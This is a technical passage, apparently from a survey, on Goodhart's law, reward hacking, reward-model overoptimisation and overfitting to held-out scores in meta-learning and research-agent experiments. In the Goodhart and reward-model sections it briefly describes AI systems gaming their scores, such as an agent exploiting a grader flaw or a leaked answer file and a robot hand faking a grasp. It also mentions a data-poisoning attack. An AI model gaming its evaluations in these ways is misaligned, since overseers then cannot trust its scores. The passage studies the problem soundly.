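More than a third of the apparent lead will disappear in use, however large the test set is. If the mismatch were the same for every candidate, the outer loop would still pick the right one, but the score would be misleading.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

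*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. These four ways do not match the three failures of held-out scores one to one.

The shrinkage formula describes regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. This happens with any inexact measure. In a held-out score, noise from the choice of examples results in sample overfitting, while noise from a mismatch that varies between candidates, as in the table, results in target mismatch.

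In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. In other cases the process changes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. When held-out scores are the objective, the corresponding failure is target mismatch. Scores on school mathematics might track general usefulness among ordinary models, but not among models that an outer loop has trained almost entirely on school mathematics.

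Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in test-taking skills, which weakens the link between their results on two different tests. A teacher who changes the grades breaks the link between grades and learning entirely. Training test-taking skills resembles target mismatch, while changing grades resembles a scoring exploit, such as reading answers from a leaked file.

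Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. According to a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for a held-out score could find and use a flaw in the grader (a scoring exploit). A fixed grid of hyperparameters can't look for flaws, although one of its settings might benefit from a flaw by accident.

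### When a better proxy score can mean a worse result

The main theorems come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if changing the policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because earning more of it never means cleaning fewer rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms.

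Unhackable proxies become almost impossible once policies can involve chance. Suppose that a proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and that we can mix the two by following the best with some probability and the worst otherwise. If another policy scores the same as a mix with a 40% chance of the best on the proxy, but the same as a mix with a 60% chance on the true reward, then switching from it to a 50% mix raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such switches are impossible only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to the usual policies of reinforcement learning, which choose afresh at every step. Their theorem also covers the set of nearly optimal policies, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't help. The only exception is when one of the rewards is the same for every policy.

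For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward but never reverses a preference. This applies to an outer loop that chooses among 50 fixed candidates, but the theorem does not show that the loop's held-out score is such a proxy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, adding the format reward raised one of the two averages of GSM8K and MATH accuracy and lowered the other, so the two averages are hackable relative to each other.

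Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this definition, an outer loop whose gains are real but smaller than they look has not hacked its score.

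### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why true reward often rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward as long as the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the optimiser reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

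This picture gives a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's is at most $\theta$. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at $\cos\varphi$ times its fastest rate. In the worst case, the same step makes an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ with the true direction, so the true reward can fall once $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90°, which is when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The optimiser should therefore stop when the proxy rises at less than $\sin\theta$ times its fastest rate. For $\theta = 30°$, this threshold is half the fastest rate.

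Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses. Without the stopping rule, the true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every drop, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to prevent a drop for every true reward within the angle $\theta$. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the guarantee no longer holds.

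An outer loop can't apply the theorem directly, because it adjusts training settings rather than the frequencies of actions, and performance isn't a linear function of those settings. The angle is also unknown. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. For a held-out score, the nearest equivalent would be an occasional test on data closer to the intended use.

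### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers who train a language model against a learned reward often penalise it for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

which is large when the new model $\pi$ often produces outputs that were very unlikely before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential.

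Suppose the starting model's chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A new model that produces such errors with probability $10/t$ raises the average reward by about 10 or more. For $t = 1{,}000$, it produces them on 1% of its outputs, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it produces them on one output in 100,000, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015. The average reward still rises by about 10 or more, but almost all the outputs are unchanged and their true quality is no better. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 however large $t$ is.

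By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. They add that independence probably doesn't hold in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence. In a similar model without a KL penalty, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors follow a power law and have a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores.

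Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from two reward models looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Accuracy is bounded because each example contributes either 0 or 1, but a score that measures how many times faster a program runs has no upper limit, so a faulty timer could make one run look a million times faster.

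### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly optimisation against a learned reward stops helping. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers to every prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

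$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has lost its entire gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the initial slope $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, and the decline, governed by $\beta$, mainly to extremal Goodhart. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier.

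Later work supports the general shape more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence but doesn't fit a law to them.

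The main revision, by Aouad and colleagues, adds the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

Allowing more divergence than about $\log M$ therefore brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and noiseless labels, the square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not retrain a language model, so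 their law still needs testing on reinforcement learning and on human preferences.

### From reward models to held-out scores

Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law where the proxy is a score on a finite sample. The rising part of their curve has a counterpart in held-out scores. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root shape of that rise to Daniel Russo and James Zou's 2016 analysis of selection bias in adaptive data analysis, and they compare reward optimisation to using noisy information to pick the best of many draws from a normal distribution. Keeping the best of 100 candidates in an outer loop is much the same problem.

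Optimisation is less likely to reduce true performance when the score comes from true labels than when it comes from a learned reward model. A learned reward model can badly misjudge answers unlike those in its training data, and optimisation finds such answers. A correct answer key grades answers correctly, however unusual the model that produced them. The score can still contain sampling error, but if that error is independent and normally distributed, selecting on it wastes effort without making the chosen model worse on average. True performance falls only if the search sacrifices it for something else that raises the score, as can happen under target mismatch.

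Best-of-$n$ also applies far more optimisation pressure than a typical outer loop. It selects a new winner for every prompt, so a single misjudged answer can decide the outcome. An outer loop selects one model by its average score over all the held-out examples, where isolated grading errors largely cancel. Errors that consistently favour the same kind of answer do not cancel, so an outer loop can still select models that produce that kind of answer.

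The reward-model results are therefore most relevant to held-out sets without a reliable answer key, such as essays graded by a language model or programs checked by an incomplete set of tests. Human labels can also be wrong in a consistent way. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They treat the gold model's judgement as the truth, so their own curves leave out this kind of error.

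## Experiments that train on the held-out score itself

Since 2017, several research groups have trained systems on a held-out score and then tested them on data never used in training. Most of these scores are computed from known answers rather than by a learned reward model, so the optimiser has few grading errors to exploit. It can still overfit the held-out sample, and the score may not match the intended target. The experiments differ mainly in how closely the held-out data resemble the final test data.

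### Training domains that stand in for the test

An image classifier trained on photographs usually does worse on sketches of the same objects. Researchers call each source of data, such as photographs or sketches, a domain. In domain generalisation, a model trains on several domains and must then work on a new one without further training.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, proposed a method called Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization (MLDG), which simulates the move to a new domain at every training step:

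1. It sets aside one or more of the training domains as stand-ins for the test.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss $F$ on the other training domains and takes a trial step of size $\alpha$.
3. It measures the loss $G$ on the stand-in domains after the trial step.
4. It goes back to the original parameters $\Theta$ and changes them to lower both losses.

The objective is therefore

$$\min_\Theta\; F(\Theta) + \beta\, G\big(\Theta - \alpha \nabla F(\Theta)\big),$$

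where $\beta$ sets the weight of the stand-in domains. For a small trial step, a first-order expansion of $G$ turns this into

$$F(\Theta) + \beta\, G(\Theta) - \alpha\beta\, \nabla F(\Theta)\cdot\nabla G(\Theta).$$

The first two terms amount to ordinary training on all the domains. The third lowers the objective when the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose a model has one parameter for its reliance on outlines and another for its reliance on textures. If the gradient is (1, 2) on photographs and (1, −2) on sketches, the dot product is −3. A trial step that lowers the loss on photographs then raises the loss on sketches by $3\alpha$. MLDG steers the model towards parameters where the same step lowers both losses.

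MLDG uses held-out domains to update the model's own parameters directly. Each training domain is held out in turn to simulate the final test domain, which is never used in training.

Li and colleagues tested the method on PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles, tested on the fourth, and averaged the accuracy over the four choices of test style. Plain training on the pooled images reached 67.2% and MLDG reached 70.0%. With $\alpha$ set to zero, which removes the trial step but keeps everything else, the result was 67.9%, so the trial step accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.8 points. Accuracy on sketches rose most, from 53.1% to 59.0%.

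It is less certain that gradient agreement explains the gain. A variant that directly rewarded the cosine of the angle between the gradients reached only 68.4%. The PACS results also lack error bars, so differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

MLDG also works for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 time steps, using six pole lengths for training and three others for testing. The policy trained with MLDG balanced the unfamiliar poles for 165 steps on average, compared with 97 for a policy trained on all six lengths pooled together. The pooled policy's results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 73 steps. When both the pole length and the cart's mass varied, the averages were 171 steps for MLDG and 144 for the pooled policy.

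### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation, and their inventors had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine of them, including MLDG and plain training, under identical conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. Two alter the colours or rotation of MNIST's handwritten digits, and the other five, including PACS, have domains that arose naturally. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm for each test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

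They argued that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, and that an algorithm without a rule for choosing them is incomplete. They compared three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** holds out a fifth of the images from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on all of them together.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains a model on all but one of the training domains, scores it on the missing one, and repeats this for each domain. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains.
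- **Test-domain validation** picks the model that does best on a sample of images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one score for each of the 20 settings, and don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark.

The average accuracies on unseen domains were as follows.

| Selection rule | Plain training | MLDG | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
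| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.2% | 64.7% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

Under each rule, no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point. On PACS, with training-domain validation, MLDG scored 84.8% and plain training 85.7%. That plain-training score was more than 18 points higher than the one Li and colleagues reported, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the gain to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that their results don't refute the earlier work, since other algorithms might also improve with further effort. But an advantage of under three points over a weak baseline is poor evidence that a method will improve on a strong one.

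Leave-one-domain-out selection imitates the real test more closely than training-domain validation does, yet it selected worse models. Most of the shortfall comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. On that dataset, plain training scored 52.0% with training-domain validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out. Without it, the average shortfall shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Leave-one-domain-out also evaluates each setting on models trained on one domain fewer than the final model, and the best settings for those models may not be the best for the final one.

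Colored MNIST also had the largest gain from test-domain validation. Invariant risk minimisation, an algorithm that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain, scored 51.8% when training-domain validation picked the model and 70.2% when test-domain validation did. Both rules chose from the same 20 settings. Sample overfitting can explain little of this 18-point difference, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fixed the settings before seeing any scores and used separate test-domain images for selection and final evaluation. Most of it came from target mismatch, because good models were available but a validation set from the training domains couldn't identify them.

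### Gradients through a whole training run

MLDG differentiates through a single trial step. Differentiating through a complete training run would show how each training setting affects the final score, but for a long time this took too much memory for large models. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) calls this derivative the metagradient and presents REPLAY, an algorithm that computes it exactly for models with billions of parameters trained for thousands of steps.

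Write $s_t$ for the state of training after $t$ steps, including the model's parameters, and $h_t$ for the update that produces the next state, so that $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, \phi)$. Let $a_t$ be the derivative of the final score $v$ with respect to $s_t$. The chain rule gives

$$a_t = a_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \frac{dv}{d\phi} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,\frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial \phi}.$$

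The calculation works backwards from the last step, so it needs every state of training in reverse order. REPLAY saves a few states and recovers the others by rerunning parts of the training. This works as long as training is deterministic, with the order of the data and all other randomness fixed. The algorithm divides the run into $k$ segments, saves the start of each, and then divides each segment in the same way. Memory grows in proportion to $k\log_k T$, and the total computation is equivalent to about $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. For 4,096 steps and $k = 16$, that means storing about 48 states instead of 4,096 and doing the computation of about four training runs.

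Exact gradients turned out not to be enough. With standard training procedures, Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients were often infinite and generally no help in improving the settings, because the slope of the score changed too abruptly from one setting to the next. They therefore devised a test of how smoothly the score responds. It runs training three times, with settings $\phi$, $\phi + hu$ and $\phi + 2hu$ for some direction $u$ and a small $h$, and computes

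$$\frac{\big|v(\phi + 2hu) - 2v(\phi + hu) + v(\phi)\big|}{h^2}.$$

A small value means the slope changes slowly, so a step along the gradient is likely to improve the score. Engstrom and colleagues use this measure to redesign training procedures until the metagradients become useful.

Their main application is choosing training data. A pool of $n$ examples has $2^n$ possible subsets, too many to try, so they give each example a continuous weight and adjust the weights using gradients. In DataComp-small, a competition to select training data for the image-and-text model CLIP, their improvement was twice as large as the previous leader's. For instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a small language model, their selection beat earlier selection methods and training on all the data. For the learning-rate schedule of an image classifier, the method only matched a grid search. Gradients are most useful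 when there are too many settings for a grid to cover.

Engstrom and colleagues also used the method as an attack, altering training data to lower a classifier's accuracy. They reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. Choosing the training data evidently gives an optimiser a great deal of control over a model's behaviour. It could also let a lot of information about the validation examples into the model, so a sealed test set matters more here than when tuning a learning rate.

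### A language model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a system called SEAL, in which one language model both proposes the training data and learns from it. Each trial has four steps:

1. The model reads some material, such as a passage of text, and writes a "self-edit", which can contain new training text, training settings or both.
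2. A temporary version of the model trains on the self-edit.
3. This updated version answers questions that were not part of the self-edit, without access to the original passage.
4. The model learns to write more self-edits like those whose updated versions answered well.

The value of a self-edit depends on the model that trains on it. A later version of the model may learn nothing from a text that was new to an earlier version, so Zweiger and colleagues collect new self-edits and scores from the current model in each round.

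They first tried PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but training was unstable. They then switched to filtered imitation, which samples several self-edits, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to reproduce them. This is a special case of the reward-weighted update. If the reward $r_i$ of each self-edit $e_i$ is either 0 or 1, then

$$\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e_i) = \sum_{i:\,r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e_i),$$

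and the right-hand side is the gradient for ordinary training on the successful self-edits. The equivalence is approximate, because the calculation ignores the fact that the reward also depends on the model's parameters.

Zweiger and colleagues don't identify the cause of the instability. One plausible explanation is that GRPO pushes the model away from every proposal that scores below its group's average. When a handful of proposals each get a noisy score, some good ones will fall below the average by chance. Filtered imitation may still copy a bad proposal that scored well by chance, but it never pushes the model away from a proposal.

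### What SEAL learned

Zweiger and colleagues' main experiment uses SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of passages and questions. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to list the implications of a passage, then trained it on the passage and the list. The outer loop ran for two rounds. In each round, the model wrote five of these lists, or self-edits, for each of 50 passages. The researchers tested each self-edit in three training runs, and the model learned from the best one for each passage. They then tested the system on 974 questions about 200 other passages.

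| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The main result is the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Training on the model's implications without reinforcement learning added 6.2 points, and reinforcement learning added the other 7.3. The final score is 0.7 points higher than with implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, but that lead is smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points for a score on 974 questions.

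In Zweiger and colleagues' example, reinforcement learning made the self-edits much longer, so they checked whether a different prompt would have the same effect. Without any reinforcement learning, the original model reached 49.3% accuracy when asked for a long list of implications and 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in several ways. Both beat the 47.0% that reinforcement learning achieved with the standard prompt. Two rounds of training on the held-out score still raised accuracy by 2.5 to 11.4 points with each of the five prompts they tried, and the best result was 55.6%. But choosing a better prompt helped about as much as reinforcement learning and took much less compute.

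Reinforcement learning added only 2.8 points when the model learned 200 passages together. The reward had measured how well the model learned a single passage, and less than half of the single-passage gain carried over.

The second experiment uses ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Here a self-edit specifies which kinds of altered examples to add, which part of the text to train on, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The model was Llama-3.2-1B, with 1 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer on new puzzles, compared with 20% before. Without any training on the examples, the model solved none.

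The 72.5% is 29 successes in 40 attempts, five on each of eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues chose puzzles that the model could solve with the best training settings, and one hand-designed configuration solved all eight. The result therefore measures how often the model picks settings that work, not how many ARC puzzles it can solve. Attempts at the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error is between 7 percentage points, if all 40 attempts were independent, and 16, if attempts at the same puzzle always had the same result. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Since one configuration works for every puzzle, the model may simply have learned to write that configuration or one like it.

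Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because computing the reward requires training and testing a model. A round on SQuAD requires 750 evaluations and takes about six hours on two H100 GPUs. By contrast, a reward for solving mathematics problems may only require checking the final answer against the key.

Zweiger and colleagues also found that the updates caused forgetting. As they trained the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. The reward covered only questions about the newest passage, so it did not penalise self-edits that damaged older knowledge. They suggest adding such a penalty.

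### A small model that learns to write rewards

Cheng and colleagues separate the proposer from the learner. In their system, Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning (DERL), a language model with half a billion parameters writes reward formulas, and other models train on those rewards. Each formula combines up to four components with ordinary arithmetic. For tasks that take many steps, $g_1$ records whether the model completed the task, while $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are average scores for its reasoning in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One formula that the proposer found is

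$$g_1 + \frac{g_2\, g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}.$$

In each outer step, the proposer writes eight reward formulas, and each is used to train a separate policy. A reward-weighted update then shifts the proposer towards the formulas whose policies did best on a randomly drawn, held-out fifth of the training tasks. After the search, a new policy is trained with the chosen formula and evaluated on a separate test.

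Cheng and colleagues tried two versions. DERL-base searches for a single formula and starts every policy from the same base model. DERL-full divides training into rounds and searches for a new formula in each, starting from the best policy of the previous round. The fresh policy then trains with the chosen formulas in the order they were found.

The main tests are two text-based simulations, ALFWorld for household chores and ScienceWorld for elementary-school science experiments. In the easiest setting, the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, and in the hardest they belong to task types left out of training. For ALFWorld, the hardest setting trains on four of the six task types and tests on the other two. The table compares DERL with three other rewards, including one from RLVMR, an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for reasoning steps.

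| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unseen types | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four components | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL-base | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL-full | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

On familiar tasks, DERL-base leads RLVMR by no more than the variation between repeated runs, but its lead is clearer on unseen task types, particularly in ALFWorld. In mathematics there was less to gain, because checking the final answer already provides a good reward. Policies trained only on MATH problems scored 59.1% on MATH with the plain reward, 60.5% with DERL-base and 60.9% with DERL-full.

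To test whether the proposer's learning mattered, Cheng and colleagues compared DERL-base with two proposers that never update their parameters, a prompted GPT-4o that could read its previous scores and a random proposer. All three proposed 56 formulas for GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the learner. The best formula from DERL-base produced a policy that scored 79.2%, compared with 77.2% for GPT-4o, 76.5% for random proposals and 75.8% for the plain reward. In another run, they reversed the sign of one reward component so that it penalised correct formatting. The proposer learned to give that component a negative coefficient, which cancelled the error, and the final policy still reached 77.8%. Training the proposer on a held-out score can therefore correct some mistakes in the reward's components.

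The search takes a lot of compute. DERL-base trains eight policies per step for five to 16 steps, which adds up to 40 to 128 policies before the final one. In the GSM8K experiment, four formulas per step worked as well as eight and took half the compute.

### Why validation and test scores rose together

Cheng and colleagues plotted validation and test scores after each outer step for ALFWorld, GSM8K and MATH. They concluded that the proposer had not overfitted the validation tasks, because the two scores rose together. Several features of the design make this result unsurprising.

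Even the longest search, with 16 steps, used only 128 scores. That is still enough for the voting attack to produce an error of about 11 points on 1,000 yes-or-no examples. But the attack needs to control the answer to each example separately, which DERL's proposer can't do. The proposer has no access to the validation tasks and receives only one number per formula. It can change only the weights and arrangement of four components, so a formula can't store the solution to a particular household chore.

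Much of the early improvement also came from avoiding obvious failures. In one ALFWorld run, three of the first eight formulas scored zero because they had unbalanced brackets, exceeded the length limit or penalised success. The average score rose from 0.44 in the first step to 0.87 in the fourth, mainly because the proposer stopped writing such formulas. The best formula in the first step had already scored 0.895, higher than the fourth step's average. A reward that prevents a policy from learning anything will fail on both validation and test tasks, so learning to avoid such rewards improves both scores.

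Telling good formulas apart is harder. In the fourth step, the proposer wrote the same formula three times, and the resulting policies scored 0.875, 0.879 and 0.893. The differences must be noise, but the update treats them as differences in quality. A longer search would spend more of its time on such comparisons and have more opportunity to overfit.

The plots also show the average of all the policies in each step. Picking a winner inflates the highest score but has little effect on the average, so parallel curves are good evidence that the proposer's typical formula improved. The curves don't show how much luck contributed to the validation score of the formula that Cheng and colleagues finally chose, but that isn't the score they report.

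### Choosing the gap between training and held-out data

A held-out score measures generalisation only across the differences between the training data and the held-out data. The final test may contain further differences.

| Experiment | Difference between the training data and the data that provide the score | Further difference in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: MLDG on PACS | Image style | A style absent from all training |
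| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz: training-domain validation | New images from the same domains | A new domain |
| Zweiger and colleagues: SEAL on SQuAD | Questions about a passage instead of the passage itself | New passages, sometimes 200 at once |
| Cheng and colleagues: DERL | New tasks of the same types | New task types, in the hardest setting |

On ScienceWorld, DERL-full raised the success rate on familiar tasks from DERL-base's 47.7% to 98.2%, and it reached 95.3% on new variants of those tasks. On unseen task types it scored 31.3%, compared with 30.1% for DERL-base, a difference well within the variation between runs. The validation tasks were a random fifth of the training tasks, so they contained the same types. An outer loop that maximises success on them does not favour a reward that teaches general habits of investigation over one that teaches procedures for those particular experiments.

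The results don't prove that the split caused the difference. Unseen science tasks may be too hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and all the other methods also lost more than a third of their success rate on them. On ALFWorld, DERL-full improved on unseen task types, from 65.0% to 76.4%, even though its validation tasks contained only familiar ones. Gains can therefore carry over to differences that the split leaves out, but the validation score doesn't measure whether they do.

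Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives a bound that separates these sources of error. A system learns from $n$ training tasks with $m$ examples each, and then faces tasks from a different source. Under standard assumptions, the expected gap between its loss on the new tasks and its loss in training is at most of the order of

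$$\sqrt{D} + \sqrt{\frac{I_{\text{shared}}}{nm}} + \sqrt{\frac{I_{\text{task}}}{nm}}.$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence between the training and test distributions, $I_{\text{shared}}$ measures how much information the system's shared parameters contain about the training data, and $I_{\text{task}}$ measures the same for what the system learns on individual tasks. The last two terms describe overfitting, and more data can reduce them. Adding tasks or examples from the same source doesn't reduce $D$. The result is an upper bound, so a large $D$ allows a large loss but doesn't guarantee one.

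For reinforcement learning, Liu splits the mismatch into differences in where tasks start, how the environment responds to actions, and what it rewards. A builder might vary these in a held-out set. Li and colleagues varied the environment's response in their pole-balancing experiment by using a longer pole, which moves differently. New task types in ScienceWorld also change what counts as success, and a held-out set with the same goals can't test for that.

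The obvious remedy is to make the held-out set differ from the training set in the same important way that real use will. If the French tutor wants her students to manage a conversation in Lyon, her mock exam should include a conversation. Similarly, an outer loop that has to find rewards for new types of task should be scored on types that the inner learner hasn't practised.

Holding out whole domains leaves the inner learner with less varied training data, and the score then depends on very few domains. In DomainBed, plain training on PACS scored 97.8% on photographs and 78.0% on cartoons, so an average over two or three styles depends heavily on which styles they are. Adding more tasks does not always solve this. Liu also analyses systems trained on a broad range of tasks for use on a narrow subset, and finds that the bound can get worse if the extra tasks have little to do with that subset.

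The experimental support for the remedy is also weaker than the argument for it. MLDG, which simulates the move to a new domain during training, did no better than plain training in DomainBed, and leave-one-domain-out validation selected worse models than an ordinary validation set. But those comparisons chose among only 20 settings. A long search optimises the score much harder, so a mismatch between the split and the intended use could do more damage.

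Cheng and colleagues' set-up would allow a more direct test. ALFWorld has six task types, so the inner learner could train on three, the outer loop could take its score from a fourth, and the last two could be the sealed test set. Comparing that search with one that uses a random split would show whether scoring on an unfamiliar task type produces rewards that work better on new types.

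## Experiments with research agents that search on a validation score

The outer loops in the experiments above adjusted image weights, training texts or reward formulas. An AI research agent, a language model that writes and runs machine-learning code, can change the whole training program, including the part that measures the result. Its proposals can therefore store far more information about the validation data and can score well by accident in more ways.

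### Validation scores as fitness

Research agents usually search over complete programs, each of which loads the data, trains a model and makes predictions. Each program's validation score helps determine which one the agent modifies next.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe an evolutionary version built at Meta. It keeps a population of $N$ programs, ranks them by score, and makes the program with rank $r$ the next parent with probability

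$$p(r) = \frac{(N-r+1)^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}(N-j+1)^{1/T}}.$$

They set $T$ to 0.2, which makes the exponent 5. In a population of ten, the best program becomes the parent 45% of the time, the second-best 27% and the third-best 15%. A language model modifies the parent or, in 15% of cases, combines two parents. Because the rule uses ranks, it works with any unit of measurement but ignores how far ahead a program is. A program that leads through luck on a few examples gets the same advantage as one that is much better.

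The standard test for such agents is MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions. The agent gets a task description and labelled data, and predicts the answers for a hidden test set. MLE-bench then ranks the agent against the human leaderboard. The medal rate is the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal. Percentile rank is $100(N-R)/(N-1)$ for an agent that finishes in place $R$ among $N$ entries. It is more sensitive than the medal rate, because an agent can climb from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task without winning a medal.

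Hambardzumyan and colleagues used a subset of 30 competitions, five easy, 20 medium and five hard. They acknowledge that many winning solutions are public, so a longer search may only give the language model more chances to recall one.

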